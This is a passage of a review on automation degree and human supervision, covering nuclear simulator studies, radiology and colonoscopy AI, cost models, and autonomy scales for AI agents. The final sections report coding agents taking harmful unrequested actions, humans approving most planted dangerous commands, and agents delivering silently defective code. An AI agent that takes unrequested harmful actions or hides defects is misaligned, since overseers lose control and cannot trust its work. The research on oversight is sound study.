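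*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the US nuclear regulator by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the automation did make mistakes. Its workload figures are the same as those in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck and colleagues, 2025), so the two publications evidently describe the same experiment.

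The 45 participants were students with no experience of nuclear plants. Each followed an emergency procedure for a total loss of alternating current, while researchers played the other two crew members. The students used a part-task simulator, which reproduces the controls needed for the exercise but not the plant's physics. In one scenario, the automation needed the student's approval at each of 25 steps. In the other, it went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time. The first scenario is like the infusion pump that needs the nurse's consent, and the second is like the pump that the nurse can only veto.

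Students responded in 7.3 seconds on average when the automation proceeded unless they vetoed it, compared with 8.8 seconds when they had to approve each step. Some of that gain may come from not having to give approvals. The students also had to acknowledge any of 12 gauges that fell below 20%. Schreck and colleagues report significantly faster responses to the gauges with the veto system, while Watkins and colleagues call the difference nonsignificant.

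Workload did not fall, contrary to the trade-off hypothesis. The students felt more time pressure with the veto system (28 out of 100, compared with 19), and their ratings during the task were also slightly higher. Some measures of brain activity and heart rhythm also suggested higher workload. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time left to object created extra work. Overall workload on the main questionnaire was low with both systems and did not differ significantly.

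The automation gave a wrong result in two of the 17 steps where students had to check an instrument or control. This could have tested the central prediction, but the researchers reported performance on the procedure steps only as response time. They warn that faster responses may come with lower awareness, but they did not measure SA in this experiment. With 45 students, there should be up to 90 wrong results for each system. Counting how many the students let through would show whether they caught fewer errors when the automation could proceed without their approval.

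A follow-up experiment with 31 students gives some idea of how many such errors people catch, though only with the consent system. The automation erred in six of 45 steps, including two of the 17 checks. If a student approved all 15 correct results and rejected a share c of the two wrong ones, the share of correct decisions would be

(15 + 2c) / 17

A student who approved everything would score 88%. The average was about 94%, so students must have caught at least half of the wrong checks. They did better when the automation suggested a rate of power change above a fixed safety limit, catching at least 73% of the errors by the same calculation. In that task they only had to compare two numbers. But the experiment tested only one DOA, so these figures cannot show whether more automation would have made the errors harder to catch.

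It is also uncertain how far results from students apply to operators. Watkins and colleagues report that former nuclear operators in an earlier study in the same programme had workload responses similar to those of students, with some differences in detail. This makes the finding on time pressure more credible for real control rooms, but it does not show that operators and students would be equally good at recognising a wrong reading. Watkins and colleagues also mention a study of alarm systems in which experienced operators preferred to reset alarms by hand, although automatic resetting was faster and took less effort. The Halden crews' poor ratings of the more automated procedures may partly reflect a similar preference.

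### How a good display could hide the effect

Endsley suggests that the display in the disputed Halden experiment may have kept the crews informed whatever the degree of automation. Suppose that an infusion pump gives the wrong dose, and consider how long a nurse takes to correct it. These times are invented:

| | Pump shows only the current dose | Pump also shows each change and the reason for it |
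|---|---|---|
| Nurse sets each dose | 30 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Pump sets each dose | 90 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Delay from the higher DOA | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |

Researchers who tested only the pump with the better display could easily miss the 10-second delay if their sample was small. They might then conclude that the DOA does not matter, when a good display had removed most of the harm. They would have to vary both the DOA and the display to discover this, and none of the nuclear experiments described here did so.

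Halden researchers have studied displays separately. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish two opposite meanings of transparency. In human factors, it usually means that operators can see and follow how the automation works. In some other fields, it means that the automation runs so smoothly that people look through it and notice only their task. Skraaning and colleagues classify MCAS, the automatic function involved in the 737 MAX crashes, as transparent in the second sense because its designers deliberately kept it out of the pilots' sight.

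*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three full-scope simulator experiments. Transparency, in the usual human factors sense, helped licensed crews in two of them. In those two, displays showed the activity of devices that each control a small part of the plant, such as a controller that holds a temperature steady or an interlock that blocks an unsafe action. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about relying on transparency for this kind of automation.

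The third experiment is probably the 2009 one, which also varied transparency while a computer ran the plant, so it should not count as additional evidence. Watkins and colleagues summarise a 2010 Halden report that may describe the same data. The transparent display improved operators' situation awareness and their trust in the automation but had no overall effect on performance. It made them worse at detecting disturbances, possibly because they could not follow the automation and the plant at the same time.

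These results support Endsley's general point that displays matter, but the support is weakest for procedure systems, the kind of automation used in the disputed experiment. Operators in that experiment reported more difficulty with the procedure as the DOA rose, which is hard to reconcile with a display that kept them well informed about what the computer was doing. The display may still have given them a good view of the plant, which would help with a stuck valve but not with an error by the procedure system.

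Evidence from outside the nuclear industry is also mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the leading model of transparency, which US military researchers developed for people working with software agents. More transparency improved performance in some tests but not in others. Its effects on workload were mostly weak, and the few results for SA ranged from no effect to a small improvement. A designer who chooses a high DOA therefore cannot assume that a transparent display will cancel its drawbacks.

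### Who took part and what failed

None of these experiments compared how well licensed operators caught the automation's own errors at several DOAs. The single-operator experiments on automation failure that Skraaning described in 2024 could help fill this gap. The table leaves out the 1998 experiment because Jamieson and Skraaning could not establish which of its scenarios were more automated.

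| Experiment | Participants | Simulator | Was there a true automation failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF, 2002 | Six people, probably mostly engineers | Full-scope | Unclear |
| Halden, 2002 (the 2020 paper) | Eight licensed crews | Full-scope | Disputed: a stuck valve halted the procedure system |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, first two experiments | Licensed crews | Full-scope | Not a test of DOA: the comparison was between displays |
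| Halden, 2009 (probably their third experiment) | Licensed crews | Full-scope | Operators helped when systems failed, but only at a high DOA |
| Qing and colleagues | 20 students | Four-screen control room | No |
| Watkins and colleagues, consent and veto | 45 students | Part-task | Yes, but without a count of the errors caught at each DOA |
| Watkins and colleagues, follow-up | 31 students | Part-task | Yes, but at only one DOA |

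## Clinicians working with AI

Medical researchers have studied trained professionals doing their own job with automation that sometimes gives wrong advice or is switched off, which the nuclear experiments mostly did not do. They have mainly studied radiologists, who look for disease in medical images, and endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera. Most of these studies compare doctors who have an AI system with doctors who do not. They can therefore show that experts do worse when automation fails, but not that the harm grows with the degree of automation. Only one small experiment, on broken arms in children, compares two degrees of automation.

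### More cancers found in Swedish screening

The best evidence on routine performance comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of breast cancer screening. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. The researchers assigned 105,934 women to either this method or screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

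Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading (p = .031). Both methods cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. This figure measures the amount of reading, not how demanding the radiologists found it, so it does not directly test the prediction that mental workload falls.

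The gain for patients is less certain than the gain in detection. The percentages come from the formula

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, a difference of 1.4. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, a difference of only about 0.2, which was not statistically significant. Most of the additional cancers found with AI would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

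Endoscopists have had a similar benefit. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, some of which were randomly assigned an AI system. The share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals with the AI and fell slightly at the others.

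Both studies include the AI's ordinary mistakes, so the benefits outweighed whatever harm those mistakes did to detection. But an average cannot show how doctors perform on the cases the AI gets wrong.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggested ratings presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct.

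Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the experiment had no comparison with unaided reading. Some of the drop could therefore have occurred because the images with wrong suggestions were harder to rate. An experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoids this problem because nine readers judged the same 20 scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The table shows how often readers in each experiment gave the right answer, which for these scans was to rate the harmless feature as unremarkable.

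| Readers' experience | Mammograms, correct suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience protected readers from false findings in both experiments, but the protection was complete only for brain scans. The brain-scan result is based on 30 ratings at each level of experience, so it does not show that experts are immune.

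Experience may offer less protection when the AI misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to interpret 60 mammograms, and then to interpret the same images six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers found to five or six.

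False alarms from the AI did not have this effect. When the AI had marked something as suspicious in the mammograms of 14 healthy women, readers correctly cleared more of these women with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). An experienced reader can examine a marked area and decide that it is harmless, but has no prompt to look at an area the AI failed to mark. People in the air traffic experiments had the same difficulty when the software failed to highlight a pair of aircraft.

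The order of the sessions is another possible explanation, because the readers always worked without AI first. If they had become more reluctant to call women back for tests by the second session, they would have missed more cancers and also cleared more healthy women. A general reluctance should also have made them miss more of the 26 cancers that the AI did mark, so their results for those cancers could help settle this.

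Eye tracking gives some evidence that the AI changed where people looked. Taib and colleagues found that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often when the AI had missed a cancer (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI). In a separate experiment with 12 radiologists (described in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025), readers with AI looked longer at lesions and spent less time on the rest of the breast. That helps when the AI has marked the right place, but they could miss a cancer elsewhere.

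Inattention cannot explain every error, however. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases. When they made their own judgement first, they still changed it to fit the wrong advice in 33.9%. In those cases, they had already read the image, so the AI's rating must have persuaded them. Asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's answer may do little to stop them accepting its mistakes.

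When wrong advice came first, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, but each group had only two people. The overall rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the radiologists saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. This is some evidence that transparency helps, although the heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same images twice.

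### Why an AI can help overall and still mislead

The losses in these experiments do not contradict the Swedish trial, because the researchers deliberately included many errors. Suppose that an AI raises readers' sensitivity by 10 percentage points for the cancers it marks and lowers it by 32 points, as in the British experiment, for those it misses. If it misses a share m of all cancers, the overall change in percentage points is

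10 × (1 − m) − 32 × m = 10 − 42m

Readers then find more cancers with the AI as long as it misses fewer than about 24% of them. The 10-point figure is invented, but the calculation shows why the proportion of errors matters. In the British test set, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%.

The British result does little to help a hospital choose between two AI systems. The hospital needs to know whether doctors catch fewer errors when the AI recommends a treatment than when it only helps them assess the options.

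### Two levels of help with broken arms

In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) compared a more automated and a less automated version of a support system. Eleven doctors and ten medical students used both versions, in random order, to diagnose forearm fractures in children and choose a treatment. The more automated version recommended one diagnosis and one treatment and explained its choice. The less automated version let users propose several possibilities and gave feedback on each. Four medical experts had written all the system's responses in advance, with errors in three of the 12 cases.

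The trade-off hypothesis predicts that people will handle these errors worse with the more automated version. Doctors scored slightly lower with it, by 0.27 points on average, but students scored 0.70 points higher. (A note under the published results gives the opposite direction, but the methods and discussion support this reading.) De Vries and colleagues suggest that experts have the knowledge to test their own ideas with the less automated version, whereas novices may rely on its feedback without being able to judge it.

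The evidence for this is very weak. The difference between doctors and students was not significant (p = .21), and a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Averaged over all 21 people, scores for these cases were about 0.2 points higher with the more automated version, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis, but it raises the possibility that the safer degree of automation depends on who is using it.

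### Polish endoscopists without their AI

Doctors who accept a wrong suggestion may still be able to read the image without help. Loss of skill is a different problem, which Bainbridge expected to develop as operators stopped practising. To detect it, researchers have to test how well people work without the automation.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The AI, introduced in late 2021, marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

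The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%. The AI was off during all these examinations, so wrong advice from it cannot have directly caused the fall.

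Something other than lost skill may have lowered the detection rate. The centres' total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. This was mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says a busier schedule could have left doctors tired or short of time. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead.

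Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The researchers also had no record of how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Endoscopists who hurried would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not changed.

On days with AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. If their skill had declined, the AI may have made up for only part of the loss. But a heavier caseload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

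Much of the fall also came from the five female endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 percentage points instead of 6. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large drops at the centres with the highest initial rates could reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In response to letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), they described the study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result.

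### Lost skill or a temporary habit

A prospective trial in Norway did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

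| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower after the period with AI than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This interval excludes a fall as large as the 31% estimated in Poland, but not a smaller one. The inexperienced group found significantly more polyps with the AI and did not do measurably worse after that period than before it. But they had on average about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

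Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Endoscopists who expect the screen to mark growths may search less carefully on a day without marks, then return to normal once the AI is permanently removed. This habit would still matter in a hospital whose AI is unavailable for a day, but the endoscopists would not have lost their skill, so they might not need retraining.

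The two studies also counted different growths, as the Norwegian figures leave out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres and the Polish ones include adenomas of any size. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). The endoscopists may therefore have missed mainly small growths, although advanced adenomas are so rare that a moderate decline would be hard to detect.

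A Japanese study makes the explanation about alternating days less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) describes a centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed the results for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. As in Norway, though, improvement with practice could have concealed a loss of skill.

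The Japanese data may show a different harm. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The researchers had matched the patients statistically instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may still have differed in how many cancers they had. If the AI did distract the endoscopists, it reduced their awareness while it was on but not their skill at working without it. Comparing doctors' unaided performance before and after they used AI would miss that harm.

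## Choosing how much autonomy to give a supervised system

A hospital buying an AI system has to decide how much to automate before researchers have settled whether more automation makes failures worse. The decision depends on how much the extra automation helps when it works, how often it fails, and how much worse each failure is as a result. The dispute over the trade-off hypothesis is mainly about how much worse failures become, and in some cases settling it would not change the decision.

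### The expected-cost rule

Sheridan and Parasuraman published a simple criterion for choices of this kind in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000). They asked whether a person or a machine should detect failures, and weighed the misses and false alarms of each by their costs and by how often failures occur. Similar reasoning can compare two degrees of automation. In a simplified form, the higher DOA is the better choice when

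(1 − p) × B > p × C

Here p is the share of jobs in which the automation fails, B is the saving on a job when it works, and C is the extra loss from a failure at the higher DOA. The condition rearranges to p < B / (B + C).

Suppose a hospital pharmacy is choosing software to prepare drug orders, with invented figures for illustration. With the less automated version, an order takes 10 minutes when the software works and 100 minutes when it fails. With the more automated version, an order takes 8 minutes when the software works and 160 when it fails. The more automated version saves 2 minutes per routine order and adds 60 minutes per failure, so it saves time overall only if fewer than 2 / 62, or about 3.2%, of orders fail. If 1% fail, it saves 1,980 minutes on the routine orders in every 1,000 and adds 600 minutes on the failures. If 5% fail, it saves 1,900 minutes and adds 3,000.

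Only the extra time a failure takes with the more automated version matters when comparing the two. A failure takes 100 minutes to sort out even with the less automated version, so the pharmacy spends those 100 minutes whichever version it buys.

The rule also assumes that both versions fail equally often, but a more automated system has more ways to go wrong. Software that recommends a treatment, for example, can diagnose a patient correctly and still give the wrong advice, because it also has to weigh the harm of unnecessary treatment against the harm of leaving a disease untreated. If 2% of orders failed with the more automated version and 1% with the less automated one, the averages would be 11.0 and 10.9 minutes, so the less automated version would be slightly better even though both failure rates are well below 3.2%.

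If the trade-off does not exist, C is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. A failure would take 100 minutes with either version, and the more automated one would save 2 minutes whenever it worked. With a small C of 5 minutes per failure, the more automated version would still save time on average until about 29% of orders failed.

The dispute therefore matters only when it could change the decision. If 1% of orders fail, more automation saves time overall unless each failure takes at least 198 extra minutes. A manager who expects failures to take no extra time and one who expects 60 extra minutes should therefore both choose the more automated software.

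### Rare failures with very high costs

Now suppose the automation fails once in 100,000 jobs. Saving 2 minutes per job is worthwhile unless a failure is at least as bad as losing an extra 200,000 minutes of work, or about 3,300 hours. A late drug order would never be that bad, but a death or a reactor accident could be.

For failures like these, the extra cost comes mostly from a higher chance of disaster:

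C = (q_high − q_low) × D

D is the loss from a disaster, and each q is the probability that a failure at that DOA leads to a disaster. If a disaster is as bad as losing 10 million minutes of work (another invented figure), the more automated system no longer has an advantage once it raises this probability by 2 percentage points.

No realistic simulator experiment could detect such a small increase. If 5% of failures led to disaster at the lower DOA and 7% at the higher one, researchers would need about 2,200 crews in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. Jamieson and Skraaning had eight crews in total. Their null result could reassure someone automating the pharmacy, but it is very weak evidence against an increase of 2 percentage points.

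Being fairly sure that the hypothesis is wrong does not settle the choice either. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that DOA makes no difference, but sees a 10% chance that a higher DOA raises the probability of disaster by 20 percentage points. The expected increase is 2 points, which is the break-even value. The engineer should also count any chance that more automation would help, for example by freeing a crew to watch the rest of the plant. Without good evidence in either direction, the decision depends heavily on assumptions about unlikely events.

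An expected value also treats one enormous loss as equal to many small ones. A hospital might reasonably refuse a small daily saving if the worst outcome is a patient's death. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria for such decisions.

### Competing advice for designers

Where people may have to take over by hand, Onnasch and colleagues advise keeping them involved in choosing and carrying out actions, even if this gives up some of the benefit of automation in routine work. In the pharmacy, that favours the less automated version. The advice relies on a boundary between analysis and action that very few experiments have tested.

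Endsley would put more barriers between a failure and an accident, including better displays, training, policies for using the automation, clear information about its limits, and tests of people and automation together in difficult and unfamiliar situations. These could make failures less serious while keeping most of the benefit of automation. In the table, a third version of the pharmacy software has a display that takes half a minute to read for each order. Together with training, the display cuts the time for a failure from 160 to 115 minutes.

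| Version | Minutes when it works | Minutes when it fails | Average if 1% fail | Average if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 14.5 |
| More automated | 8 | 160 | 9.5 | 15.6 |
| More automated, with display and training | 8.5 | 115 | 9.6 | 13.8 |

If 5% of orders fail, the third version is the best of the three, so the pharmacy would not have to choose between speed and safety. If 1% fail, the display takes slightly more time than it saves. It is hard to know in advance whether a display will save 45 minutes. Transparent displays had mixed results in nuclear control rooms, with the weakest results for automation that runs whole procedures.

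Jamieson and Skraaning see no reliable pattern for estimating how much harm a failure would do. They prefer to build prototypes and test them with skilled operators in realistic simulators. They compare the designer to a bridge builder, who must start with intuition before turning to objective tools.

This is good advice for a system like the pharmacy software, where a trial could easily reveal an extra hour per failure. It is less helpful when the danger is a slightly higher chance of disaster, because a prototype can pass every affordable test and still be more dangerous than the system it replaces. For systems whose failures could kill people, it seems wiser to assume that more automation has some extra downside and to pay for barriers as well, since a display or a training course usually costs little compared with an accident.

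### Whether level scales help designers

David Kaber, who ran the 1999 experiment on levels of automation with Endsley, defended the use of levels in a 2018 position paper. He accepted that the experiments had given inconsistent results, but wanted researchers to make their models more detailed instead of abandoning them. He considered the levels useful and was reluctant to discard them without a replacement.

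Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model with poor predictions is not handy, and that the lack of a replacement does not make it better. They also doubted that researchers would ever collect enough data to support more detailed models. Price had warned in 1985 that designers lacked the data on human performance needed to divide work between people and machines, and probably always would. Jamieson and Skraaning thought this was still true more than thirty years later.

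Practical experience gives some support to the critics of levels of automation. The airlines had tried rigid levels before dropping them. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, told the 2014 workshop that his technical group had been reviewing levels of automation over five or six meetings. The group considered them an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

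Kaber pointed to driving as a success for scales of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to a car that can drive itself anywhere at Level 5. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the 2016 version excluded automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both can take over part of the driving, and wondered how well a scale with such gaps could guide designers or regulators. By contrast, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting AI systems by risk, cites the driving levels as an example of a scale that can anchor regulation and industry practice.

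Both views can be right, because the driving levels mainly describe who is responsible for what. At Level 2, the driver has to supervise the car constantly, while at Level 3 the driver has to take over when the car requests it. A regulator can use this distinction without knowing how quickly drivers take over, but the level number does not predict that speed, so a designer who needs to know it has to test it.

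Some design questions do not fit on a scale of levels of automation. While planning how crews would work in highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and colleagues had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with a single one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

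Designers can also let the division of work between operator and system change during the task, which is called adaptive automation. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. Adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety measures, such as recovery from failures, by about 0.30. It also lowered workload. Switching in response to an event or the operator's state worked better than switching when the operator's performance dropped, and some operators found the latter stressful.

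These figures are probably rough, because the confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The comparison group also mixes fixed automation with manual work, so we can't tell from the averages whether adaptive automation is better than a well-chosen fixed level. Johnson warns that an operator may wrongly expect a system that adapts by itself to handle an emergency.

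### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Similar scales have appeared for AI agents, which use an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
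| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck and approves important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

They describe autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can stop for approval before every action, and a weak one can run unsupervised on a simple task. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. ARC uses the same five levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones.

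Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a person then becomes steadily more involved until the agent reaches a required success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs, but not how well a supervisor would catch its mistakes. If the required rate is 95%, an agent can qualify for Level 5 while failing one task in 20, with nobody in a position to correct the failures. The procedure also partly measures capability, because an agent that often fails will get a lower level than one that succeeds, even if neither ever stops to ask.

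The level numbers mean different things on different scales, so the effect of a rule that limited agents to "Level 3" would depend on the scale used. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI acts as a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the collaborator at Level 2 and the consultant at Level 3.

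Some of the new scales refer to the older research. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels and matches them to ranges on the scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea vehicles. The mapping places the levels in a familiar order but provides no evidence about how well people will supervise agents at each one.

AI agents can also be as hard to rank as the two medical systems that could not be ordered by DOA. One coding agent might submit its plan for approval and then carry it out without interruption, which gives the user more control over the plan. Another might make its own plan but ask permission for every command, which gives the user more control over how the plan is carried out. The difference matters because people seem to treat the two kinds of approval very differently.

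### Approving commands and approving plans

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has published detailed figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

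Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may simply have given the agent harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures do not include the errors users missed, so they cannot show whether experienced users supervised better.

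A later experiment did measure missed errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who had to approve the agent's commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to an automatic check that blocks risky actions. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). The published totals give the full comparison:

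| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This resembles the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the result applies to a first failure, which most automation experiments measure poorly. The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects.

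On these figures, automating the approvals involves no trade-off, because the automatic check saves the user time and stops more dangerous commands than manual approval does. It is harder to decide whether a person should also approve every command. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

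Whether it is worthwhile to have people approve commands depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose each approval takes 5 seconds and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. At the testers' success rate, approvals would take about 2,400 hours for each additional dangerous command people stopped. That is far too much time to protect a practice project, but it could be reasonable for a company's main database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The review would have to be much more careful than the testers' to be worth the time.

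Reducing the number of requests might make people more careful. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because they caught an error. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command. This fits the advice of Onnasch and colleagues to keep people involved in choosing actions, but gives less support for involving people in every step of carrying out those actions.

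Another option is to require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic's February report estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a person would have to review only about eight of every 1,000 actions. But the agent or an automatic check would have to recognise those actions, and Feng and colleagues point out that identifying consequential actions reliably may be difficult.

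Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each group.

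### Errors that look like finished work

A dangerous command is visible in the request, but an agent can also deliver finished-looking work with a hidden mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in others it had a defect that made the final checks fail, and in others it had a defect that the checks did not detect.

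People readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail but often missed the silent ones, even when they were highly confident in the code. Some ran only general checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some saw that evidence but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people could keep sending requests and approving actions while attending only to whether the result seemed to work. How often a person interacts with an agent is therefore a poor measure of supervision.

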